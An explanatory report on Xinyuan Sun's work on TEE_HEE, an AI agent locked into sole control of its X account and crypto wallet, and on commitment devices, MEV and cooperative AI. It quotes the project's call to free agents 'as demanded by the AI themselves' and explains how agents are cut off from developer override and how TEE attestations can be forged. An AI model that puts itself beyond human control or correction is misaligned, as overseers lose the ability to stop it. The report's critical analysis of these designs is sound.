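# Xinyuan Sun's stated views on autonomous AI agents, self-custody and human oversight

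## Xinyuan Sun's work and the technical background

Xinyuan Sun, who goes by sxysun online, is a researcher at Flashbots, an organisation that studies markets on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of accounts and transactions that many independent computers keep in sync. Much of Sun's work since 2023 concerns AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through accounts and software tools. In October 2024 Sun and five others released an agent named TEE_HEE with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and deliberately locked themselves out of the wallet and, for one week, the social media account. The question behind the experiment is whether an AI agent should hold accounts and money that no human can take back.

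It doesn't arise for most agents, which run on rented servers under an owner's account. The owner can shut them down at any moment, and the company that supplies the model can do the same by banning the account. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) distinguish autonomy from sovereignty. An autonomous agent perceives, decides and acts without continuous human oversight, though some higher power may still be able to take control of it. A sovereign agent operates where no higher power can override its decisions. They report that people have deployed thousands of agents meant to be sovereign, with a combined market value of $10 billion in December 2024. That figure is the market value of tokens tied to the agents, not the amount of money the agents control.

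Larger firms have since moved in the same direction. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". Molly White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling any such agent that its best possible investment was to transfer all its assets to her. The joke refers to a real weakness of language models, which can mistake text they read for instructions.

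### Sun's work at Flashbots

Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, lists Sun as a researcher at Flashbots. Flashbots mainly studies maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever can choose, order or insert transactions before they become final. Sun's more applied work is on Teleport, a Flashbots project that lets people give a program limited use of a social media account. The MEV Letter, Flashbots' weekly digest, also links Sun to Dstack, a framework for running ordinary software inside protected hardware.

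Sun has also helped to run a series of meetings on crypto and AI. On 7 May 2023 Sun was the contact person for a day on the two fields at Zuzalu, a temporary community of technologists. The organisers started from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's 2016 argument that people who design blockchains and people who worry about dangerous AI are both trying to control a complex and clever system with a simple and rigid one. A small invitation-only workshop on commitment devices followed, then a public workshop on 27 July 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with speakers from MIT, Google DeepMind and JP Morgan. Sun is listed first among the eight organisers of the ICML workshop, which took place before TEE_HEE existed. The summary in Sun, Calinescu and colleagues' *Agentic Markets Workshop* calls the cooperation and safety of AI models "a necessity" as they gain autonomy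 in high-stakes markets.

### Who wrote what

The fullest statement under Sun's name alone is *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, an undated deck of 67 slides on AI alignment and MEV. Without a date, it is hard to say whether its views came before or after the joint work. A list of resources on trusted execution environments, a form of protected hardware, also includes Sun's solo talk from 2024, "physical unclonable functions for socially unpredictable humans", under fully autonomous agents.

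Sun's other substantial works all have co-authors. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, November 2023) examines what could go wrong when AI agents rely on binding promises to cooperate. Of Sun's five co-authors on the paper, three work at the Ethereum Foundation, one at the investment firm Pantera Capital, and one at Flashbots and Imperial College London.

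Nous Research, an AI company, published the TEE_HEE announcement on its website under six online names: ropirito, sxysun, socrates1024, karan4d, rpal_ and dillonrolnick. Phala, which made some of the software the agent ran on, dates the launch to 29 October 2024 in *truth of AI Agent* and says karan4d and sxysun introduced the agent on X that afternoon. The project's code repository, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024) by Nous Research and Teleport, dates from the same day.

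Two weeks later, sxysun and Schlegel (2024) gave a talk at Devcon, *Conditional Recall*, about what players in a game could gain from a credible way to forget things. In October 2025 the talk became a paper, also titled *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025). The paper cites another joint paper from 2025, on confidentiality agreements between parties that negotiate through AI, with Sun as the third of five authors.

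The last two joint works are lighter. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a livestreamed magic show in which volunteers lent out their Twitter accounts for a single tweet each. *TEE.CEO* presents a 2024 hackathon project by Sun and six others, an "AI Catgirl CEO" named Sxysama with one half for public chatter and another for keeping secrets. Sun also has an X account, @sxysun1, but this record includes no posts from it.

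These texts are co-authored, so they show what several people were willing to publish together and are limited evidence of Sun's own views. The TEE_HEE post, for example, contains both sober paragraphs about password resets and a call to set AI agents free "as demanded by the AI themselves". Outsiders cannot tell who drafted which passage, who would have cut it, or who was joking.

Overlap between texts helps a little in identifying Sun's own views. The TEE_HEE post remarks that people cannot deliberately forget a password once they have seen it, and Schlegel and Sun wrote a paper about agents that can commit to forgetting. Sun is the only person credited on both TEE_HEE and the paper, so the idea is very probably one that Sun holds. The evidence is stronger for the view that MEV threatens cooperation, which appears both in the 2023 paper and in the slides that Sun signed alone. No similar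 overlap supports attributing the passages about freeing AI agents to Sun.

### Keys, protected hardware and binding promises

In practice, money on Ethereum belongs to whoever knows a secret number called the private key. To move funds, the holder uses the key to produce a digital signature, which the network checks without receiving the key. Self-custody means that the owner holds the key instead of a custodian. If Ana leaves her coins with an exchange, the exchange has the key, so it can help her when she forgets her password, but it can also freeze her money. If she instead keeps the only copy of the key on a slip of paper at home, nobody can freeze her money, but she can't recover it if the paper burns.

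A software agent can hold a key too, but unlike Ana, it runs on somebody's computer. Whoever administers that computer can normally read the agent's memory, copy the key and spend the money. This hardly matters for an ordinary program, because the administrator is usually the owner or someone the owner pays, but it matters a great deal if the goal is to keep the owner from using the key.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to solve this. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter, even with full control of the operating system. Intel, AMD and ARM all have versions, and Nvidia offers one on its AI chips, where Schlegel and Sun cite a performance loss of no more than 7%. For example, a program on a rented server can generate a private key inside the protected area and never send it out. The hosting company should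 not be able to extract the key, but a TEE does not stop it from seeing that something is running or from switching it off.

An outsider, though, has no obvious way to tell a genuine TEE from a developer's laptop. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running inside. The statement contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. On the Intel hardware that TEE_HEE used, Phala explains, one of these fingerprints grows step by step as the machine loads its software. It starts as a string of zeros, and for each component the machine computes

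$$r_k = H(r_{k-1} \,\|\, m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the component's own fingerprint, $H$ is the hash function and the double bar means joining the two strings end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so an operator cannot slip in an extra component and then tidy up the record.

A patient who wants to put a medical question to an AI model on a stranger's server can first check which program the server is running. The patient's software computes the fingerprint of the published program, compares it with the one in the attestation, and checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If everything matches, the server is running the published program. This doesn't show whether the program gives good answers, which is the more worrying question for AI agents. Language models make errors and invent facts, as Hu and colleagues point out, and locking a flawed agent inside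 tamper-proof hardware may make the damage worse.

The hardware has also proved less secure than these descriptions suggest. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge attacks that infer secrets from timing and patterns of memory use. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a more drastic attack named WireTap, disclosed on 30 September 2025. Researchers with less than $1,000 of equipment obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and could then forge attestations for Intel's older SGX design. Four weeks later a second attack, TEE.fail, reached Intel TDX, the newer design on which TEE_HEE had run. Both attacks target the physical machine, so a careful data centre can guard against them. But for an agent meant to be safe from its own operator, the main threat is the person with physical access to the machine. Flashbots' *Explore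 alternative TEE designs* says that the organisation's products "rely heavily" on TEEs and that the world needs far better ones than it can currently buy.

A commitment device is a mechanism that binds a party to a future action and lets others know that the party is bound. Sun's slides introduce it with a character named Kim, who has a box that everybody knows will faithfully carry out whatever Kim delegates to it. Kim is about to play a prisoner's dilemma with Don, a game in which both do better if both cooperate, yet each is tempted to betray the other. Kim could instruct the box to "cooperate if Don cooperates, otherwise betray". Don, knowing this, no longer gains from betrayal. If Don didn't know about the box, it would bind Kim without changing Don's behaviour. On Ethereum, programs that run on the ledger can serve as the box.

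MEV arises because someone has to operate the box. Sun and colleagues call this operator the mediator, who collects, orders and carries out other people's commitments, and they describe MEV as the side effects of mediators acting strategically. One of their examples is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If Ana bids 100 and her nearest rival bids 60, Ana should pay 60. But an auctioneer who has seen both bids can add a fake bid of 99, so that Ana pays 99 and the extra 39 is extracted value. On Ethereum, the block producer has a similar role. It decides the order of pending transactions, so it can buy just before a large purchase pushes the price up and sell straight after. Sun uses "MEV" more broadly in the slides, for value lost in any contest that starts and finishes before the commitment device has time to react.

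Seen this way, MEV and AI agents raise similar problems. A developer who holds an agent's passwords is in the auctioneer's position, able to see everything and intervene unnoticed. Someone who has spent years working on the problem of dishonest auctioneers might therefore ask first how to stop the developer from cheating, while an AI safety researcher would more likely ask how to stop the agent.

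### What it means for an agent to own something

People use the word "own" for at least three relations: controlling something, holding it in law, and benefiting from it. These often go together closely enough that nobody needs to separate them, but a family trust splits them, and AI agents split them further. In a family trust, the trustee controls the money and legally holds it, while a child gets the benefit.

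Technical control of an account means being able, in practice, to use it and keep others out. The TEE_HEE post treats this control as all there is to ownership: "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". By that standard, many supposedly independent agents own nothing. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous in 2024 for its cryptocurrency fortune, as independently managing its own Twitter account and wallet. But according to the TEE_HEE post, a human copied the bot's words and posted them by hand, and the bot's creator also held the passwords. Control can also be partial. In the magic show, Sun and colleagues explain, each volunteer still owned the Twitter account, while the TEE held only an access token, a revocable permission to act on the account without its password.

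Legal title depends on whose claim a court would recognise. EigenCloud has built a self-funding AI cartoonist and has an interest in promoting such agents, but its *From wallet to company* concedes that by default they have no standing to hold assets, sign agreements or take on liabilities. An agent may therefore fully control a wallet without legally owning any of its contents. If the agent causes a loss, the injured party will have to find a person or company to sue.

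People can benefit from an agent without controlling it or having any legal claim to it. According to Phala's timeline, an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token named $TEE 34 minutes after the TEE_HEE announcement. The token had no connection with the agent or its makers, who said they were not affiliated with any token, yet its nominal value reached $45 million. Whoever sold at a good moment made money from TEE_HEE.

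The TEE_HEE paper uses "exclusive ownership" to mean that the agent has technical control of its accounts that no one else, including the developer, can exercise. The phrase does not specify who holds legal title to the accounts or who profits from them.

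## How an AI agent was given sole control of its accounts

Sun and the five other TEE_HEE authors wanted to improve on Truth Terminal, the chatbot with the cryptocurrency fortune. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, made it from an open Llama model fine-tuned on conversations with a modified Claude Opus, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. How much the bot did by itself is unclear. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* describes Ayrey as approving its posts and deciding whom it interacts with. Ayrey credited the bot with creating a website for a token, but Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* reported that it had not.

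The TEE_HEE post for Nous Research grants that operators may relay a bot's words faithfully, but says that nobody outside can check. It calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. A developer who knows the password can post as the AI or delete its posts without followers being able to tell. Even an honest developer can't remove the suspicion by promising to forget the password, because nobody can verify that a person has forgotten something.

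Developers can also make money by cheating. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or authorise salary payouts.

### The handover

After the password on an X account is changed, its former owner can still request a reset by email or phone, post through a linked app, or use a browser that is still logged in. For TEE_HEE, a program inside the TEE had to close all of these routes so that no human ever saw the new passwords.

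The program started with email, since whoever controls the linked email address can reset the X password. It opened a browser inside the TEE and asked the developers for the address and password of an account at Cock.li, an email provider. After checking that the account had no recovery options, it changed the password to a new one it had generated. The authors had considered running an email server inside the TEE, but chose Cock.li because it allows accounts with no recovery address and its password page is easy to automate.

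Next the program logged in to X, generated and set another new password, and replaced the linked email address with the one it had just taken over. It then deleted any phone number, disconnected linked apps and ended all open sessions. Otherwise, an old app could have kept its access token and continued posting without the password.

The program then obtained its own token, which let it read, post and send direct messages. The authors thought using a token was tidier than continuing to click through the website and less likely to trigger X's checks for suspicious behaviour. From then on, the agent posted every 30 minutes.

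Giving the agent sole control of its wallet was much easier. The program generated an Ethereum private key inside the TEE and never passed it to any outside service. No human had ever held the key, so there was no existing access to revoke.

These steps lock out the developers, but not the companies that host the accounts. Staff at Cock.li could presumably still reset the email password, then use the email account to reset the X password. The authors don't discuss this possibility.

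### What a stranger could check

The program requested its attestation immediately after resetting the X password. The authors list four important parts:

- a fingerprint of the whole machine image and its startup settings
- the hardware configuration, which shows whether the firmware is a version known to be secure
- a chain of signatures leading back to Intel
- a free field, which the program filled with the name of the X account

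The free field connects the hardware to the account. According to the authors, the program can produce an attestation with that username only after it has taken over the account. A stranger has to read the code to confirm this.

Phala published instructions for the rest of the check. The stranger first verifies Intel's signature, then recomputes the running fingerprint of the startup process from its three logged entries and compares the result with the attestation. One of the entries is the fingerprint of a configuration file that names the program to run. The developers couldn't publish this file because it also contained the agent's API keys (passwords for outside services). Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the file has the right fingerprint and names the published program, without revealing the file itself. The stranger can then download that program and look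 for backdoors.

Verification was harder than the post suggests. The post says anybody can download the code from GitHub and reproduce the measurement. But Phala admits that the underlying system image was "not fully reproducible", and mentions reproducible application images only as something to encourage in future. If a build isn't reproducible, compiling the published source may give a different fingerprint from the one in the attestation. Anyone checking it would then have to reverse-engineer the compiled program, which far fewer people can do. The post still has "TODO" in several places where links to the evidence should be, although the project's README, copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, does link to the attestation.

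*Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide on the Flashbots forum, warns that even its own method of checking guarantees "build integrity, not code quality".

### The puppet and property arguments

Sun and the co-authors divide an agent into a body and its property. The body is the language model, the agent's memory and the code loop that connects them, and the property is the agent's accounts. Outsiders may look at the body as long as nobody can tamper with it, but the property must also be kept secret, because anyone who learns a password shares the account. They therefore define property as what one can independently defend. By that definition, an agent has only borrowed an account if a developer knows the password, because the developer can take the account at any time.

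From this they conclude that an AI without an attestation of exclusive ownership is "not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet". That doesn't follow from their premise, which is that outsiders can't tell whether someone else controls the AI. The argument does give outsiders a good reason not to rely on an unattested agent's independence, particularly when they are about to send it money.

They also claim that only TEEs make exclusive ownership achievable. Most blockchains are public, so they can't store a password. The authors also rule out three cryptographic methods, saying only briefly that the job requires storing secrets and computing on them. They probably had a different limitation of each method in mind. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data, but somebody has to hold the key that decrypts the result. Whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof about a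 password normally has to know the password. Multiparty computation splits a secret among several machines, but enough of them acting together can rebuild it.

The case against multiparty computation is the weakest. If five unrelated organisations each hold a share of a key, the developer doesn't have the key as long as the five don't collude. Using a TEE also requires assuming that the chip does what Intel says and that nobody has broken into it. Both approaches therefore require trust, but the paper presents the TEE as requiring none.

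The Nous Research post, which also appeared on Medium, is milder in tone than the project's README. The post promises "secure guardrails", says the technique makes it "difficult" for developers to interfere, and puts its declaration of independence for pet rocks in an appendix titled "Thoughts". The README requires the transfer of control to be "technically irreversible", but both documents describe a timer that released the account passwords to the developers after seven days.

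### What the agent still depended on

TEE_HEE's language model did not run inside the TEE. The program sent each request to OpenRouter, which passes queries to AI models, and posted the reply. The project's post says it was "explicitly relying on trusting OpenRouter", though the appendix declares, "We believe not in trust, but in attestation." If someone at OpenRouter had swapped the model for a cheaper one, or written the replies by hand, the attestation would have looked the same.

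Grigor and colleagues call TEE_HEE the "PET Rock" prototype and judge it "limited in scope". Their own system is a partial remedy, in which an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection and certifies that an answer came from a particular service. This typically makes the first request 15–80% slower. But they assume that the service is honest, so the method would not have removed the need to trust OpenRouter. Running an open model inside a TEE with a protected graphics chip would come closer to removing it, and they estimate that this would reduce speed by no more than about 30%.

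Grigor and colleagues also separate two properties that the TEE_HEE post doesn't distinguish. Authentication means that an output came from the declared agent. Independence from the host also requires that whoever runs the machine can't covertly steer the agent by delaying or suppressing its messages. The researchers say their own system achieves only authentication. TEE_HEE's host couldn't write the agent's tweets, but it could control when the agent posted by cutting the connection.

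X had even more power, because it could suspend the account or cancel the token at any time. The developers also kept some power, since whoever had signed up for the services whose API keys were in the secret configuration file could presumably close those accounts. Only the Ethereum wallet came close to the authors' standard of property, because no company could freeze it, but an agent without a working model could do little with the money.

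The post describes AIs as "genuine subjects" with their own values and purposes, but the attestation shows only that a particular program, written by humans, ran without interference. Control of an account is not evidence of a will, and a model's statements about itself don't settle whether it has one. In *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), Ayrey remarks that Truth Terminal claims to be sentient, but that it has also claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey himself.

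### Forged attestations

When TEE_HEE launched, Phala wrote that even "hackers with physical access to the hardware" could not tamper with the agent. The *TEE.fail* research showed a year later that they could (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can infer secrets from the repetitions. The device cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

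With it they extracted the key used to certify attestations from an Intel machine in good standing. They could then sign attestations for programs running with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that one forged attestation contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attack also defeated the guarantees of every application built on Dstack, the framework TEE_HEE had used.

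A developer of an agent like TEE_HEE who has access to a suitable machine could therefore steal such a key, write an attestation with the right fingerprints and username, and then run the account by hand. A stranger following Phala's instructions would find nothing wrong, because every later step relies on Intel's signature being genuine. There is no sign that anyone did this to TEE_HEE. But its developers say they could pull the plug on the machine, and if they meant that literally, they had the physical access the attack requires. "Provable" autonomy was supposed to make the developers' honesty irrelevant, but it doesn't do so if a developer can open up the server.

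Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues say the problem arises because chipmakers design server TEEs for data centres and leave physical security to the operator, while many cryptocurrency projects use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. TEE_HEE uses a TEE for that reason too.

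*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two risks besides physical attacks. A manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE, and an earlier flaw, ÆPIC Leak, let attackers forge attestations using software alone.

Some writers still describe these agents as if the hardware were secure. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which appeared ten months after TEE.fail, says that when an agent runs in a TEE, no one, "its deployer included", can extract its keys. One of its examples is Spore.fun, where agents with their own wallets launch tokens to pay for their upkeep and breed successors.

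### Proving where the machine is

Chipmakers can't fix existing processors with a software update, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. Most responses therefore involve trying to prove that the machine is somewhere an attacker can't reach. Phala now acknowledges that an attestation identifies the program but doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

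*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses a second security chip, the TPM, which keeps its own record of what a server loads at startup. The cloud company certifies that the TPM belongs to it. The protected program includes a fingerprint of the TPM's key in its attestation, and the verifier checks that both chips recorded the same startup. This prevents an attacker from pairing a certificate from a real data centre with an attestation from a machine elsewhere. Five of the six authors are affiliated with Flashbots, including Andrew Miller, who is socrates1024 on the TEE_HEE team.

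Intel has proposed a simpler method, in which a machine's owner signs a statement containing the machine's unique identifier. Sakurai extends the method to chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, and measures an added delay of about five milliseconds on Intel machines.

All of these proposals replace trust in the developer with trust in whoever vouches for the building. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That is plausible for a small wallet but less so for a very large one. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* concedes that a stolen server could keep producing valid "cloud" attestations until someone revoked its certificate. Sakurai's design lets any organisation vouch for its own machines, which is useful to a bank's customers. But if the developer of an AI agent vouches for the agent's server,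 outsiders must again trust the developer.

A longer-term answer is hardware that protects its secrets even from someone in physical possession of it. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants open chip designs that outsiders can inspect, with keys that the chip regenerates from tiny accidental variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. This mechanism is called a physical unclonable function. It is named in the title of Sun's 2024 solo talk, and the TEE_HEE post mentions it as part of what makes exclusive ownership possible. Such chips are still years away, because the signing component alone is a four-year programme and the full processor still needs a feasibility study.

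## Why agents that can bind themselves might cooperate better

Sun was arguing for commitment devices six months before the joint paper on cooperative AI and nearly 18 months before TEE_HEE. The slides for "Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices" are undated, but Flashbots Collective's *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol* (2023), the programme for the Zuzalu day on crypto and AI, lists Sun's talk of that name for 7 May 2023.

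Sun defines aligning an AI broadly, as choosing desired outcomes. This is coordination, whether the parties are AIs, humans or teams of both. A popular way to coordinate is for the parties to bind themselves in advance, so by Sun's definition, research on binding promises is also research on alignment.

The slides illustrate this with Kim, Don and the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperation between language models, gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, whatever Don does, Kim gains 1 by betraying. The same is true for Don, so both betray and get 1 each.

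Under Kim's conditional instruction to the box, Don gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for betraying, so Don cooperates. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the condition is essential. If Kim promised to cooperate no matter what, Don would betray Kim and get 3.

### Who keeps the gain

Letting the box handle payments creates a problem, because Kim can then offer to cooperate only if Don cooperates and also pays 1. That leaves Don with 1, the same as under mutual betrayal, and Kim with 3. If Don can use the box too, Don can make the same demand of Kim.

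Somebody also has to run the box, and Sun makes this mediator a third player. Call Kim A, Don B and the mediator C, and let $v$ be the total that a group can obtain:

$$v(A)=v(B)=1,\qquad v(C)=0,\qquad v(AB)=2$$

$$v(AC)=v(BC)=3,\qquad v(ABC)=4$$

Without the mediator, Kim and Don betray each other and get 1 each. All three together can secure cooperation, which is worth 4. Kim and the mediator can get 3 between them by demanding the payment, which leaves Don with 1.

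A split is stable if no group could do better by breaking away, and game theorists call the set of stable splits the core. Kim and the mediator must receive at least 3 of the 4, so Don can't get more than 1. By the same reasoning, Kim can't get more than 1. Each could get 1 alone, so neither will accept less. The only stable split is therefore 1 for Kim, 1 for Don and 2 for the mediator. Cooperation raises the total from 2 to 4, and the mediator gets the whole increase.

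Sun suggests that this would happen through an auction. The box is worth an extra 2 to whoever wins the use of it, so Kim and Don bid against each other until the full 2 goes to the mediator, leaving them no better off than they would be without the box.

In a companion set of slides, *MEV and Credible Commitment Devices*, Sun also tries the Shapley value, a standard formula for fair division. It pays each player their average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join, which here is 4/3 each. But Kim and the mediator would then get 8/3 between them, when they could get 3 by making their own deal at Don's expense.

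The mediator's windfall depends on setting $v(AC)$ at 3, which assumes that Don will cooperate and pay for no gain. If Don refused out of spite, Kim and the mediator would get only 1. An equal split between Kim and Don, with nothing for the mediator, would then be stable too.

Competition would also weaken the mediator. If a second mediator could do the same job, neither could charge a fee, because Kim and Don could use the other one. But Kim and Don could then each hold out for 3 with only 4 to share, so no split would be stable.

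Binding promises can also make threats credible. In the companion slides, Sun imagines agents who commit to making everyone else miserable unless they hand over the whole surplus. Dafoe and colleagues raise the same worry about research on commitment in general. They ask whether devices that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion. Kim's box isn't such a device, since it doesn't need Don's consent.

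### Agents that outrun their commitments

Even a blockchain that mediates honestly needs time to collect commitments, carry them out and announce the result. Sun calls this time the blocktime. Suppose Ana wants to sell some tokens and Ben wants to buy the same number. They would save on fees by trading with each other, but they can't arrange it within one blocktime, so each sends an order to an automated pool, where faster bots profit at their expense.

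From cases like this, Sun builds a seven-step argument that some misalignment will always remain:

1. Commitments align and coordinate agents through enforcement, and through everyone knowing about the enforcement.
2. Commitment devices have a speed limit.
3. In games slower than the device, people can largely achieve alignment and know how to do it.
4. Intelligence has no speed limit.
5. Intelligent agents will therefore play games that start and finish before the device can react.
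6. Many of those games turn out badly, and their payoffs are tied to those of slower games.
7. So there will always be some misalignment.

Step 4 is false as written, because computation takes time and no signal can outrun light. Another slide has the more careful wording that intelligence has "(almost) no limit". The argument can still hold after this correction, since it only requires some agents to be faster than the device. Some agents will probably remain faster than blockchains, because a blockchain's many distant computers have to agree on a result, while a trading bot can act alone.

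But speed alone doesn't make serious harm inevitable. A market can collect all the orders that arrive within an interval and fill them at a single price, so that arriving first brings no advantage. Fast bots would still exist, but they would have less to gain. The argument supports the conclusion that some misalignment will always be possible, and the market's design affects how much damage it does.

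Sun's four remedies fit this weaker conclusion. People could slow the agents down, speed up the commitment devices, find a way to coordinate that has no speed limit, or limit the number of games that go wrong. Sun develops the last of these, mainly through privacy. For example, the dishonest auctioneer had to see Ana's bid before faking one just below it, so being fast doesn't help if the bids stay hidden until the auction closes.

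### Coordination and wrong goals

Sun's slides call MEV games "exactly same as the AI alignment/coordination game". The abstract in the Zuzalu programme is more cautious, equating the MEV problem with cooperative AI and "a large part of AI alignment".

The cautious version is easier to defend. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a human has priority over a machine and wants it to have the right preferences. They call cooperation "horizontal" because several parties' preferences count, and researchers take those preferences as given. Kim's box is a tool for the horizontal problem. It changes what Kim and Don do without changing what they want, so two AIs with bad goals and a perfect box could cooperate very well on something no human wants.

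Solving the vertical problem doesn't solve the horizontal one either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that capable agents can produce disastrous results together even when each is faithful to its own principal. For example, two well-aligned bargaining agents might ruin a deal that both owners wanted.

Sun's comparison is still partly useful. MEV researchers assume that trading bots are clever and selfish, and look for rules that limit the damage rather than trying to reform the bots. That is a sensible approach to an AI whose goals nobody can verify. However, designers can work out which fee or penalty will deter a trading bot because they know it is there to make money. They may not know a misaligned AI's goal, and then they can't tell what would deter it.

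### Dishonest mediators

By November 2023, Sun and five co-authors had written a paper for a NeurIPS workshop arguing that existing research on cooperative AI often assumes a trusted mediator without saying so.

In one of their examples, algorithms let an agent learn by looking at its opponent's internal parameters. Companies may not want to reveal these parameters, so they might show them to a mediator who vouches for them. The mediator could take a bribe to misreport them at little risk, because no single agent would have proof. Agents that suspected this might go back to guessing from each other's behaviour and lose some of the gains from cooperation.

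An honest mediator wouldn't solve every problem. The paper cites experiments in which agents learned to offer each other payment contracts, and one agent learned to propose terms that gave it nearly all the gain, the same tactic as Kim's demand for payment. Sun and colleagues expect agents in real use to compete to be the one proposing terms, for instance by flooding the network so that rivals' commitments never reach the mediator.

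They want researchers to study decentralised devices, which use cryptography to reduce the mediator's discretion. At the time, these required a lot of extra computation. By the paper's figures, proving that a neural network the size of GPT-2 had run correctly added 10 to 20 times its normal running time. Such a proof also can't show that the inputs were true, so a user could still lie to the mediator.

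The paper calls for testing how well AI agents coordinate when they can use such devices, across many kinds of games and with real incentives. It reports no experiment of its own.

### Experiments with language models

Tewolde and colleagues have since run part of that test. They put six language models through four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and found that all of them consistently defected when no mechanism supported cooperation. They then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play, reputation, a mediator to whom players could delegate their move, or contracts with payments. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play worked far less well when the models' partners changed. Cooperation rose further when the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common.

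This is good evidence for the first half of Sun's argument, that binding promises help selfish agents cooperate. It doesn't test the second half, because the mediator in the experiment was trustworthy, its plan was public, and it took no share for itself. In Sun's three-player game, the mediator's interests cause the problem.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents write their own contracts. Two players cross a small board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs the other's chips. In one version, they can promise to provide chips for each other's later steps, but they can also break that promise. A contract carries out the promise automatically, and under one type of contract, a player who doesn't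 have the promised chips scores zero.

The contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. But the six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, are well behind today's best. Each model also played against a copy of itself, and agents from rival companies may find it harder to agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers don't currently train language-model agents for strategic dealings with competitors or adversaries.

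### Promising to forget

Sun's privacy remedy keeps information away from agents that might exploit it. *Conditional Recall* covers the harder case where an agent has to see the information first. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others know that someone has taken it. For software, a TEE could do the same by running a program that outsiders can check and that deletes the data afterwards.

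In game theory, an information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart. The pill merges some of these sets. A player who could previously distinguish "she offered me 4" from "she offered me 10" must now act the same way in both cases. The other players see that the player has taken the pill and can plan around it.

The clearest use is in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox decades ago. Schlegel and Sun's example is an American agent in Moscow who wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB puts down the money and detains the seller while it checks the list. If it doesn't want the list, its officers take the pill and get their money back. If it does, it can make the seller take the pill so that nobody else can buy the names.

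An AI buyer could do this inside a TEE, reading a dataset and then either paying for it or deleting it. This works best when the buyer can judge the goods without leaving the protected area. The KGB would have to follow people and open files to check a list of spies, which would create records that the pill wouldn't erase.

Forgetting can also protect the weaker side. In another example, the mafia extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, because the murders frighten later victims into paying more. An owner who forgets alone gains nothing, but if all the owners publicly forget the mafia's record together, its reputation becomes worthless and it accepts low offers.

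### The forgetful monopolist

Schlegel and Sun write in their introduction that forgetting makes "more efficient equilibria" possible. They list a seller who can credibly forget as one example, but their numbers for that case show the opposite.

A shop that already has plenty of stock can sell the same customer one item on each of two days. The item is worth the same amount $v$ to the customer on both days. The shop knows only that $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

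If the seller remembers the first day, the equilibrium price that day is 0.3. A customer who buys reveals a high value and faces a price of 0.6 the next day, while one who refuses is offered 0.3 again. Customers anticipate this, so only those with $v$ of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. A customer with $v$ of exactly 0.6 gains 0.3 whether they buy on the first day or wait.

The probability that $v$ is above 0.6 is 0.4, and those customers pay 0.9 over the two days. The probability that it is between 0.3 and 0.6 is 0.3, and those customers pay 0.3 once. The seller's average revenue is

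$$0.4\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.3=0.45$$

The paper prints the two weights the wrong way round, but its total is right.

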